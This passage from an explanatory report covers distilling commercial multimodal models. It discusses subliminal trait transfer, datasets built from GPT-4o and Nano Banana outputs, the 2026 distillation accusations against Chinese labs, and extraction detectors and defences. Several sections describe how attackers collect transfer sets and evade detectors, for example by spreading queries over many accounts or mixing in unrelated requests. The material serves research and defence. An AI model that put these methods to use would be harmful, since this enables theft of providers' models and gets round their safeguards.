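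The effect also occurs when the training data includes images. Hatami and colleagues trained a vision-language model, the teacher, to prefer pictures of one animal. They then showed it images of one to eight coloured shapes and asked it to count the shapes and write eight numbers from a range set by the count. They trained a student model on 8,000 of these images and answers, then had it choose among pictures of six animals. In the strongest case, the student chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a student whose teacher had no preference. When the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always writing the most likely ones, the difference shrank to 1.6 points. Preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, transferred even less reliably.

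Training on text alone can change how a model processes images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, the students, on number lists from teacher models instructed to love a certain animal, colour or style. In 53 of 56 students, the internal vectors for unrelated images moved towards the teacher's favourite. An image generator that used a cat-loving teacher's student to read its prompts drew cats more often, by 8.9 points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Colours and styles barely changed. Students of a teacher that hated cats also led the generator to draw more cats, so the numbers mainly transmitted the subject rather than the teacher's opinion of it.

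For extraction, these results matter most when the attacker starts from the victim's own public base model, as in StolenLoRA. Such a copy might inherit a bias that the attacker never asked about and couldn't find by reading the transfer set. Researchers deliberately gave the teacher models in these experiments strong preferences, and nobody has shown that the weaker tendencies of a commercial model transfer in the same way.

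### Style and ability

In 2023, Gudibande and others found that language models imitating a stronger one can pick up its style faster than its ability. The chest X-ray copies fit this pattern, since their reports scored fairly well but showed little sign of recognising disease. Models can even pick up style from unrelated answers. In the panda experiment, Hatami and colleagues had the models explain their choices, removed the animals' names, and compared the wording on images where all three models had made the same choice. The student's word overlap with its teacher was 14.5 out of 100, clearly above the comparison student's 8.8, though most of the student's wording was still its own.

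Later work shows that ability can transfer too. Vision-R1 improved at mathematics by training on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, which exercised the skill directly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a less expected case. A teacher that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered general instructions unrelated to counting, and a student built on the same Qwen model gained 16.8 points at counting letters after training on those answers. A comparison student trained on the base model's answers scored 26.6%, level with the base model. When the researchers trained only the attention weights of both teacher and student, the student gained 32.5 points and reached 59.8% accuracy.

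The gain disappeared when the student had a different base model from the teacher. A Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. So an attacker who starts from an unrelated model probably has to send queries that exercise each ability the copy should have.

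## Are commercial multimodal models being copied in practice?

Researchers openly train models on pictures and text generated by commercial multimodal models, and several teams have published these data sets. Covert copying by companies is harder to assess. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of extracting American models on a large scale, but most of the skills they listed were text skills such as coding and reasoning. Only Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot AI clearly includes images, and Anthropic did not say how many of the queries contained images.

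### Open data sets of commercial outputs

The first of these data sets contained text about images. LLaVA had to rely on a text-only GPT-4, but after OpenAI released GPT-4V, researchers could send images directly to the model. ShareGPT4V and ALLaVA are two early collections of text that GPT-4V wrote about images, meant for training smaller open models.

Later data sets contain pictures generated by a commercial model. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents 91,000 examples from GPT-4o's image generator. About 45,000 pair a prompt with a picture, and the other 46,000 each contain an original picture, an editing instruction and the edited result.

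The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the text. Gemini wrote some prompts by combining attributes such as an object, a background and a style, with the objects taken from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and GPT-4o generated the images. It wrote other prompts by describing existing pictures from ALLaVA. For the edits, Gemini wrote an instruction for one of 14 kinds of change, and GPT-4o carried it out. The paper is unclear about whether GPT-4o also generated new images for the ALLaVA descriptions. In the method section, the descriptions are paired with the original pictures, but according to the introduction, GPT-4o generated all 91,000 images.

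Chen, Cai and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B, an open model from DeepSeek, on these examples for six hours using eight graphics processors, and called the result Janus-4o. Janus-4o scored 0.80 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what its prompt asks for, up from Janus-Pro's 0.76. Most of the gain came from prompts that give different objects different colours (0.58 to 0.70) and prompts with two objects (0.85 to 0.92). A single evaluator compared the two models' pictures for 52 prompts and preferred Janus-4o's for 27, Janus-Pro's for 11 and neither for 14.

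Before the training, Janus-Pro could not edit pictures. Afterward, it scored 3.26 out of 5 on ImgEdit, an image-editing test, slightly above the 3.17 of Step1X-Edit, an open model trained on about a million examples. The researchers did not train Janus-Pro on the same number of edits from another source, so their experiment can't show how much of the new ability depended on GPT-4o.

Other teams have since built larger datasets in the same way. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls using commercial image models as teachers "a rapidly dominant paradigm". The data also reaches developers who never query the commercial model. *InternVL-U* (2026), which describes an open model that interprets and generates images, lists ShareGPT-4o-Image and at least three similar collections among the model's training data.

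Some researchers use a commercial generator to train a different kind of model. *Leveraging Image Generators to Address Data Scarcity* (2026) used Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, to create pictures of forest floors together with maps that mark each plant species by colour. These pairs can be used to train a model that maps young forests. Other commercial generators did worse with the same prompt. Nano Banana 2 mislabelled some plants, and Grok Imagine used colours that matched no species. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested Nano Banana's pictures as the only training data for diagnostic models. Both studies use the generator as an oracle model and don't try to reproduce it.

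### How copying an image generator differs

An attacker who copies the leaf service sends a picture and stores a label. With an image generator, the attacker sends text and stores a picture, and that picture is what the copy learns to produce. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, write the transfer set as

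$$D = \{(p_i, x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad x_i \sim V(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is a prompt and $x_i$ is the picture that the victim $V$ returns. The attacker starts from a public image generator and trains it further on these pairs.

The shortage of suitable images that limits attacks on classifiers mostly disappears when the target is an image generator, because a language model can write as many prompts as the attacker can afford to send. Copying an image-editing service also requires some source images, but the attacker can use public photographs or images the victim model generated earlier.

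Janus-Pro converts each picture into a sequence of tokens, much like words in a sentence. The training loss therefore has the same form as the loss for copying a radiology report, except that the tokens come from GPT-4o's picture. For edits, the copy also receives the original picture. Chen, Cai and colleagues randomly hid half of that picture's tokens during training so that the copy would not rely on them too heavily.

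A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns from the same pairs differently. The attacker adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the victim's picture, and the copy learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the prompt $p$ and the noise level $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p, t)\|^2\,\big]$$

The attacker does not need the victim's own noise or intermediate steps for this, only the finished picture.

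The symbol $\sim$ in the transfer set means that the victim's answer is partly random. Two requests for "a red bicycle" produce two different bicycles, so a copy that draws a third has not made a mistake, and the usual definition of fidelity, agreement on individual answers, no longer makes sense. Gao and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the copy's pictures follow the same distribution as the victim's. Their experiments test a narrower goal, imitation of an artist's style, and the default victims are versions of Stable Diffusion adapted to 28 artists.

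The victim's mistakes can also be mismatches between the prompt and the image. If the prompt asks for a red hat and the victim draws a blue one, a copy trained on this pair learns to confuse the colours. GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M, a dataset of edits by OpenAI's gpt-image-1, used GPT-4o to compare each original image with its edited version and rewrite the instruction to match the actual change. In the hat example, the corrected prompt would ask for a blue hat. Like other ways of cleaning labels, this should make the copy more accurate but less faithful to the victim.

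Researchers copied models with image outputs well before these data sets appeared. In 2021, Sebastian Szyller and others extracted image-translation models, which turn one picture into another, such as a selfie into an anime portrait. These models take images as queries, so an attacker still needs suitable pictures.

### Do commercial outputs teach more than open ones?

In *ScaleEdit-12M*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from the Janus-4o study. They trained one open model, UniWorld-V1, separately on five sets of commercial edits and on several sets made with open tools. They resampled every set to a million examples, so each edit in a set of 40,000 appeared about 25 times.

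The researchers also made ScaleEdit, their own set of 12 million edits. Open models such as Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.1 Kontext made the edits, and an open vision-language model discarded bad results. The table gives scores out of 5 on ImgEdit and out of 10 on GEdit, a second editing test.

| Training data for UniWorld-V1 | Source of the edits | Edits in the original set | ImgEdit | GEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
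| None (before training) | – | – | 3.26 | 4.85 |
| OpenGPT-4o-Image | GPT-4o | 40,000 | 3.37 | 6.06 |
| ShareGPT-4o-Image | GPT-4o | 46,000 | 3.49 | 6.07 |
| Nano-consistent | Nano Banana | 150,000 | 3.21 | 5.02 |
| Pico-Banana | Nano Banana | 400,000 | 3.42 | 5.99 |
| GPT-Image-Edit | gpt-image-1 | 1.5 million | 3.51 | 6.12 |
| NHR-Edit | open tools | – | 3.19 | 5.66 |
| ScaleEdit | open tools | 12 million | 3.50 | 6.15 |
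| *GPT-4o itself, for comparison* | – | – | 4.20 | 7.49 |

Training on the best set of commercial edits closed 48% of the gap between UniWorld-V1 and GPT-4o on GEdit, and 27% on ImgEdit. Most of the older sets made with open tools did worse, and some lowered the model's scores. But ScaleEdit did as well as the best commercial set, so a developer can get the same improvement without querying a commercial model. Chen, Cui and colleagues made ScaleEdit, so they have an interest in this result. The open models that made its edits may also have learned from commercial pictures.

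A dataset's size is a poor guide to its value. Training on the 46,000 edits in ShareGPT-4o-Image gave slightly better results than training on the 400,000 in Pico-Banana. With Janus-Pro as the starting model, the gap on ImgEdit was much larger, 2.96 for ShareGPT-4o-Image against 2.01 for Pico-Banana. Chen, Cai and colleagues reported 3.26 for ShareGPT-4o-Image with the same starting model, so the training settings matter too.

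The improvement was uneven across skills. After training on each full commercial set, UniWorld-V1's GEdit score for changing a subject's motion rose from 1.85 to between 4.90 and 6.69, and four of the five versions scored above GPT-4o's 5.41. Its score for editing text in a picture rose only from 1.15 to at most 2.49, far below GPT-4o's 8.45. Bagel, another open model, could already edit text fairly well and scored between 6.79 and 6.93 after the same training. The commercial examples seem to have done little to add an ability the starting model lacked, though few of them may have involved written text.

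Scores on edits that require reasoning changed even less. On RISEBench, a test of such edits, GPT-4o scored 28.9%. UniWorld-V1 scored 2.2% before training on commercial edits and between 2.2% and 5.0% after. Bagel scored 6.1% before and between 5.8% and 7.2% after. On KRIS-Bench, a test of edits that need factual knowledge, the study lists identical starting scores for the two models. One row is probably a copying error, so the reported gains on that test are unreliable.

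*GRADE* (2026) reports a similar gap between commercial and open models on edits that need specialist knowledge. Nano Banana Pro met all the requirements in 46.2% of cases, while the best open model did so in 2.7%. Such gaps do not rule out transferring these skills through extraction, because the open data sets mostly contain ordinary edits, and an attacker who wanted to copy the reasoning would send queries that require it.

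### The accusations of 2026

None of the open data sets shows what a company with a large budget and no intention of publishing would do. Most of the public evidence about that comes from companies that say they are victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of sending more than 16 million queries to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 queries per account.

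Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of DeepSeek's exchanges, Claude graded other answers against a list of criteria instead of writing answers to imitate. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on Claude's judgment.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the underlying records. In the same post, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

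Other American companies made similar reports that month. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and alleged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

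Parts of the advisory warrant caution. The agencies write that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after that period and months after the first version of R1. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, though OpenAI lets anyone download it. A model's presence on the list therefore does not prove that a company gained access to it improperly.

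On 30 September, OpenAI reported a separate campaign. According to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators wanted its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't see. This reasoning can be more useful for training than the final answer, as DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions were for Vision-R1. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

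The number of closed accounts suggests that the campaigns have continued since then. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a November statement in which OpenAI said it was banning thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week.

### Were images among the targets?

The three most detailed accounts contain only a few references to images.

| Account | Accused company | Skills the account lists | Connection to images |
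|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision | Clear for computer vision, likely for computer use |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers | None listed |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Coding, tool use | None listed |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Moonshot AI | Training methods, software engineering, mathematics | An image generator among the models used, but no visual skill |
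| NSA, CISA and FBI | Alibaba | Software engineering, customer service, "image/character creation", training methods | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | Protected reasoning | None described |

Computer vision is the clearest case, because each query would presumably contain a picture and a question about it. That would make this ordinary extraction of a vision-language model. A computer-use agent operates a computer for its user, usually by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click. Copying one would mean collecting screenshots paired with the actions Claude chose.

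Anthropic did not say how Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were divided among the four skills. If Moonshot alone sent images, images appeared in at most about a fifth of all the exchanges Anthropic reported, and possibly far fewer.

The agencies list both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same image generator, among the models that Moonshot used. Moonshot may have collected pictures from it, as Pico-Banana did, but none of the skills listed for Moonshot are visual.

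The phrase "image/character creation" in the entry on Alibaba is harder to interpret, because the agencies attribute it to data from GPT-5 and several Claude models, and the Claude models answer in text. The phrase might refer to code that draws pictures or to written descriptions of fictional characters.

At least one provider says that a competitor set out to copy its model's ability to process images. None of these public accounts identifies where the images came from or how closely a resulting model imitates Claude on visual tasks. It is also unclear whether anyone has used techniques like ADA-Steal's altered photographs outside research, and a company that can collect ordinary pictures and screenshots has little need for them.

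### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

Anthropic and the US agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to distilling a competitor's model without permission. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Chinese officials, in meetings in Chengdu in July, defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

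The coverage includes less from the accused companies. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about research papers that describe training on OpenAI's outputs. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but the article contains no reply.

Reuters notes that distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A company that ignores these rules breaks an agreement with the provider. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers who break the company's rules may lose access or face other penalties.

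Whether the same conduct breaks the law may depend on the country, the means of access and what the company took. Lying to open an account could create legal problems unrelated to distillation. US officials warned in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft, which is a weaker claim than a court finding that it did.

Extraction can be legal and done openly. Chen, Cai and colleagues, for example, published pictures generated by GPT-4o to make its abilities more widely available. Whether that breaks OpenAI's terms depends on whether Janus-4o counts as a competing model and whether an exception applies. It is even less clear whether the terms bind someone who downloads the finished data set, because that person may never have agreed to them.

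Much of the Chinese activity is also public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. In one 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The examples Reuters describes in detail all involve text or code. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

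### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

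The number of queries doesn't settle the dispute. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would total 300 million. Both are a small fraction of the trillions of tokens on which developers first train a large language model. But developers use far less data in the later stages, where they teach a model to reason, use tools or follow instructions. Chen, Cai and colleagues gave Janus-Pro a new ability with 91,000 examples, so a few million well-chosen ones could matter a great deal.

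A convincing answer would require training the same model with the commercial data, without it, and with an equal amount of data from other sources, similar to the comparison in the ScaleEdit study. Only the accused companies could run this comparison on their own models. For image editing, outputs from open tools worked as well as the best commercial outputs, which suggests that developers don't have to copy a commercial model to make this kind of progress. This may not hold for coding or reasoning, where the accusations are concentrated.

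White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that abilities gained through distillation may not hold up over time, as American companies get better at detecting and limiting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection and limits would be a serious problem for a company that needs fresh answers from each new American model. They would matter less to a company that has already trained on older answers, because blocking its accounts does not remove what its model has learned.

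## Can a provider detect extraction or make its answers less useful for it?

A provider can make extraction slower and more expensive, but no defence described here reliably stops an attacker who sends ordinary-looking pictures and records the finished answers. Some defences look for suspicious queries so the provider can block an account before the attacker has collected much. Others change or withhold part of the answer so a copy trained on it learns less. Researchers have tested most of these defences on image classifiers or text-only models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the largest reductions, but these concern the models' hidden reasoning, not their answers about images.

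### Distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed an early general detector, which looks at how far apart a customer's queries are. For each new query $x_t$, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer:

$$d_t = \min_{j<t} \|x_t - x_j\|$$

PRADA assumes that an honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. It measures the fit with a standard test, the Shapiro–Wilk test, and raises an alarm when the fit is poor.

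An attack from that period, by Nicolas Papernot and others, shows why this could work. The attacker starts with a few real images and makes a new one from each by raising or lowering every pixel value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a picture of a handwritten digit with $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels, the distance between the new image and the old one is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, unless some pixels were already close to black or white. The collection doubles each round, so 100 real images become 3,200 after five rounds, 3,100 of them made with this fixed step. Their distances cluster around one value instead of forming a bell curve.

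Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected all the earlier attacks they tested, with no false alarms. Those attacks assumed that the attacker had few real images and had to construct the rest. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) compare ten earlier defences in *FDINET* and credit PRADA only with catching such attacks, which alter a few real images. They rate it ineffective against attacks that use large collections of public pictures, as in Knockoff Nets, or trained generators.

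Realistic generated images weaken the test because they can be as varied as photographs. If an attacker uses Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 different birds, no fixed step separates one picture from the next. Thesia and Suthar found that PRADA reduced the success of their attack, DiMEx, only from 84.9% to 61.2%. ADA-Steal, the attack on the chest X-ray model, might be easier to notice because it changes every pixel value of a photograph by the same amount. But its first 500 queries were unaltered photographs, which a distance test would be unlikely to flag.

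### The defence proposed with DiMEx

DiMEx searches inside Stable Diffusion for informative pictures. Thesia and Suthar designed a defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, that uses two checks to recognise this search. It assumes the attacker chooses new queries based on earlier answers and sends them in order from one account.

For the first check, the provider trains $N$ small models on different parts of the victim's training data. The *consensus score* of a query $x$ is the share of small models $S_i$ that give the same answer as the victim $V$:

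$$C(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[S_i(x) = V(x)\big]$$

If two of five small models agree with the victim, the score is 0.4. The defence flags queries that score below a chosen threshold, on the assumption that pictures optimised against one model will confuse others. A blurred photograph from an honest user may also score low because it is hard to classify. Thesia and Suthar suggest dividing the training data by class or at random, but dividing by class could make the check fail. If each of five small models learned only two of ten classes, at most one of them could name the right class, and even a clear photograph would score no more than 0.2.

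The second check follows the victim's internal feature vectors from query to query. Let $h_t$ be the vector for query $t$ and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ the step from the previous one. The *drift score* is the average cosine between consecutive steps over the last few queries:

$$S = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\cos\big(v_{t-j},\, v_{t-j+1}\big)$$

A score near 1 means that the queries keep moving in one direction. The defence flags the account when the score is too high.

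Thesia and Suthar tested the checks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only its top label.

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| Consensus check alone | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Drift check alone | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

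The cut to 21.6% is hard to interpret because the paper never defines attack success. It could be the share of attacks that escape detection or the share of queries that get an answer. A provider would draw very different conclusions from the two, because if 21.6% of queries still get answers, an attacker can send about five times as many to get the same number of answers. Attack success does not appear to mean fidelity, since DiMEx's reported fidelity on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries was 83.1% with hard labels and 88.5% with probabilities.

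### Would an honest user trigger the drift check?

The defence would probably mistake an honest user who keeps refining one image for an attacker. For example, a designer might upload a photograph, brighten it a little, upload it again and repeat this ten times. If each change moves the feature vector in the same direction, the cosines between the changes are all close to 1, which the defence treats as a sign of an attack. Thesia and Suthar did not test such a user.

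They assume that honest queries are independent of each other and therefore score about 0. The assumption is reasonable for some customers, but the score doesn't follow from it. Suppose the feature vectors are independent draws with total variance $\sigma^2$. Two consecutive steps share the vector $h_t$, with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[v_t \cdot v_{t+1}]}{\mathbb{E}\|v_t\|^2} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

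After a step to an unusual picture, the next step tends to lead back towards the ordinary ones. A random walk, in which each picture is a random change to the previous one, has a score of 0.

| What the customer sends | Expected drift score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures | about −0.5 |
| One picture with a new random edit each time | about 0 |
| One picture edited steadily in the same direction | up to 1 |

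Customers who send unrelated pictures are therefore less likely to trigger false alarms than the paper suggests. The customers at risk are those who send many similar pictures, as users of vision-language models often do. For example, a doctor may send neighbouring slices of one scan, and a computer-use agent sends a screenshot after every click.

The calculation also casts doubt on the explanation of how the check catches DiMEx. The attack draws altered pictures independently in a cloud around each promising point, so queries within a cloud should also score about −0.5. Any steady drift would have to come from moves between clouds. Thesia and Suthar do not report drift scores for the attack or for honest users, which would show whether their explanation is right.

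Applying the defence to a vision-language model would take further work. The consensus check would need a rule for when two written answers agree, and the small models would have to write answers of their own. An attacker could weaken the drift check by mixing in unrelated queries or spreading queries over several accounts.

### Queries outside the model's field

A provider can also check whether queries resemble its model's training data. FDINET, a detector by Yao and colleagues, selects typical training images of each class and measures how far the features the model computes for a query lie from the features of those images. A second model learns to recognise attackers from these distances. On traffic signs, FDINET could raise an alarm after 50 queries with an average confidence of 96.08%, and it detected DFME, the attack that trains its own image generator, with 100% accuracy. Different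 accounts running the same attack produce similar distances, so FDINET could link cooperating accounts with over 91% accuracy.

This assumes that the attacker's pictures differ from the training data and that the provider offers a narrow service, such as a chest X-ray model. A simple filter that rejected anything but X-rays could have stopped ADA-Steal at its first query, but it might also turn away a doctor who photographs an X-ray with a phone. A general vision-language model has no comparable boundary, since its customers may legitimately send pictures of mushrooms and traffic signs as well as X-rays.

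Yao and colleagues also considered an attacker who adjusts the features of each query before sending it, and report that FDINET could still detect the attack. They tested only classifiers, using four image datasets, including one of skin cancer.

### Few attackers among many customers

When attackers are rare, even an accurate detector flags more honest users than attackers. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts belong to attackers, and its detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest accounts.

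| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 90 |
| Honest users | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker, so a provider that banned every flagged account would lose 111 honest customers for each attacker it removed. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest account in 11,000.

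A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 81 attackers and about 100 honest users would fail both checks, so about 45% of the accounts flagged by both would be attackers. In practice, two checks often make some of the same mistakes. For example, both may flag an honest customer who sends thousands of similar pictures.

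A customer's chance of triggering a false alarm also grows with the number of queries they send. The DiMEx defence lowered accuracy for honest users by 1.4%. If wrongly flagged queries caused the entire drop, and each query had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrongly flagged, a customer who sent 100 queries would have a $1 - 0.986^{100} = 76\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. A warning or a request for identification would then be more sensible than a ban.

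A flagged account is more likely to be fraudulent when a campaign uses many accounts. If 24,000 of the million accounts were fraudulent, the number Anthropic reported in February 2026, the same detector would flag 21,600 of them and 9,760 honest ones. About 69% of the flagged accounts would then be fraudulent. But with so many accounts, each can behave more like an ordinary customer, so the detector may no longer catch 90% of them.

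In the campaigns Anthropic describes, resellers spread the traffic over networks of accounts and replaced any account the company closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with unrelated customer requests. An individual prompt, such as a request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning, could look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations of it arriving from hundreds of accounts were suspicious.

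Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts as well as unusual behaviour within one. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent similar queries at coordinated times. Looking for coordination is probably the most useful detection method for multimodal services, because it works whether a query contains text or an image. However, it can only detect attackers who coordinate several accounts, so it would miss one person using a single account to send the 1,500 photographs that ADA-Steal requires.

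### Changing the probabilities

A provider that cannot recognise attackers can alter the answers for everyone. *Prediction poisoning*, a defence for classifiers by Orekondy and colleagues, changes the returned probabilities so that they pull a copy's training in the wrong direction. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the defence looks for the change that most alters the direction of the training gradient while keeping the answer useful. With $y$ for the true probabilities, $\tilde y$ for the altered ones and $g$ for the gradient each would give the copy, the problem is roughly

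$$\max_{\tilde y}\; \text{angle}\big(g(\tilde y),\, g(y)\big) \quad \text{with } \tilde y \text{ close to } y$$

Suppose the leaf service gives "diseased" a probability of 0.7 and an attacker's copy currently gives it 0.6. Under cross-entropy, training changes the copy's raw score for "diseased" in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, so returning the true 0.7 would raise that score. Returning 0.55 instead would lower it. "Diseased" is still the top answer, so an honest user who reads only that word notices no change. The provider cannot see the copy, so it has to estimate the gradient with a model of its own.

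The defence relies on the attacker training on the probabilities. An attacker can instead keep only the top label, which is still correct as long as the provider doesn't change the order of the answers. This loses information, but the Knockoff Nets copies trained on top labels alone kept most of their accuracy. Yao and colleagues note that defences of this type do not apply when the service returns only hard labels.

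The defence makes answers less useful to honest users who need the probabilities. A farmer who treats plants only above a 60% chance of disease would treat the leaf if the model reported 0.7 but not if it reported 0.55.

A provider has much less room to alter a written radiology report, because the service returns no probabilities and the words have to be true. Changing "a small pleural effusion" to "no pleural effusion" would corrupt a copy's training data, but it would also mislead the doctor. Changing it to "a small amount of fluid around the lung" would be harmless to the doctor, but a copy could learn the same finding from either sentence. A defence for text therefore has to make answers worse for training while keeping them useful to the reader.

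### Changing the words

*Antidistillation sampling*, which Yash Savani and others proposed in 2025, tries to make a language model's step-by-step reasoning less useful to attackers who train on it. The model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The defence shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

To estimate the harm, the provider uses a small *proxy* model in place of the unknown student. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on tasks the provider wants to protect and $g = \nabla \ell$ the direction in which changing its weights raises that loss fastest. A training step of size $\eta$ on the token $y$ changes the weights by $\eta \nabla \ln p(y)$, so the loss changes by approximately

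$$\eta\; g \cdot \nabla \ln p(y)$$

Computing this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be slow. But moving the proxy's weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ changes $\ln p(y)$ by about $\epsilon\, g \cdot \nabla \ln p(y)$, which contains the same product. The provider can therefore keep a slightly damaged version of the proxy, with probabilities $p^{+}$, and compare the two:

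$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\ln p^{+}(y) - \ln p(y)}{\epsilon}$$

A token that the damaged proxy finds more likely than the original does is a token that would do damage in training. Running each proxy once gives $\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary. The victim then samples from

$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{\ln p_V(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\, \Delta(y)\Big)$$

where $p_V$ is the victim's own probability, $\tau$ controls how random its choices are and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

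Suppose the victim is choosing between "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, and the values of $\Delta$ are −1 and 1. With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of "thus" rises to 0.64, which is harmless because the solution means the same with either word. If the choice were between "no" and "small" before "pleural effusion", the same shift would change the diagnosis. The formula doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a false statement. It only makes the output unlikely to include tokens to which the victim assigns very low probability.

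Savani and others tested the method on text-only mathematics problems. Students trained on the altered reasoning did worse than students trained on ordinary samples from a teacher of similar accuracy, even though the proxy and the student were different models. A stronger defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy, so honest users would get less accurate answers too. The provider also has to run two small models for every token.

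The experiments did not include images. Mathematics suits the method because a solution can use unusual steps and still reach the correct answer. A radiology report, by contrast, consists mostly of findings that each matter to the reader. The method also leaves the final answers available, so it offers less protection against an attacker who wants image descriptions than against one who wants reasoning.

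### Several versions, and data that resist learning

Wang and colleagues, who developed StolenLoRA, briefly explored defending against it with diversified deployments, in which the provider adapts a public base model in several ways and serves more than one version. The defence assumes that the attacker starts from the same base model and tries to recover one particular adaptation.

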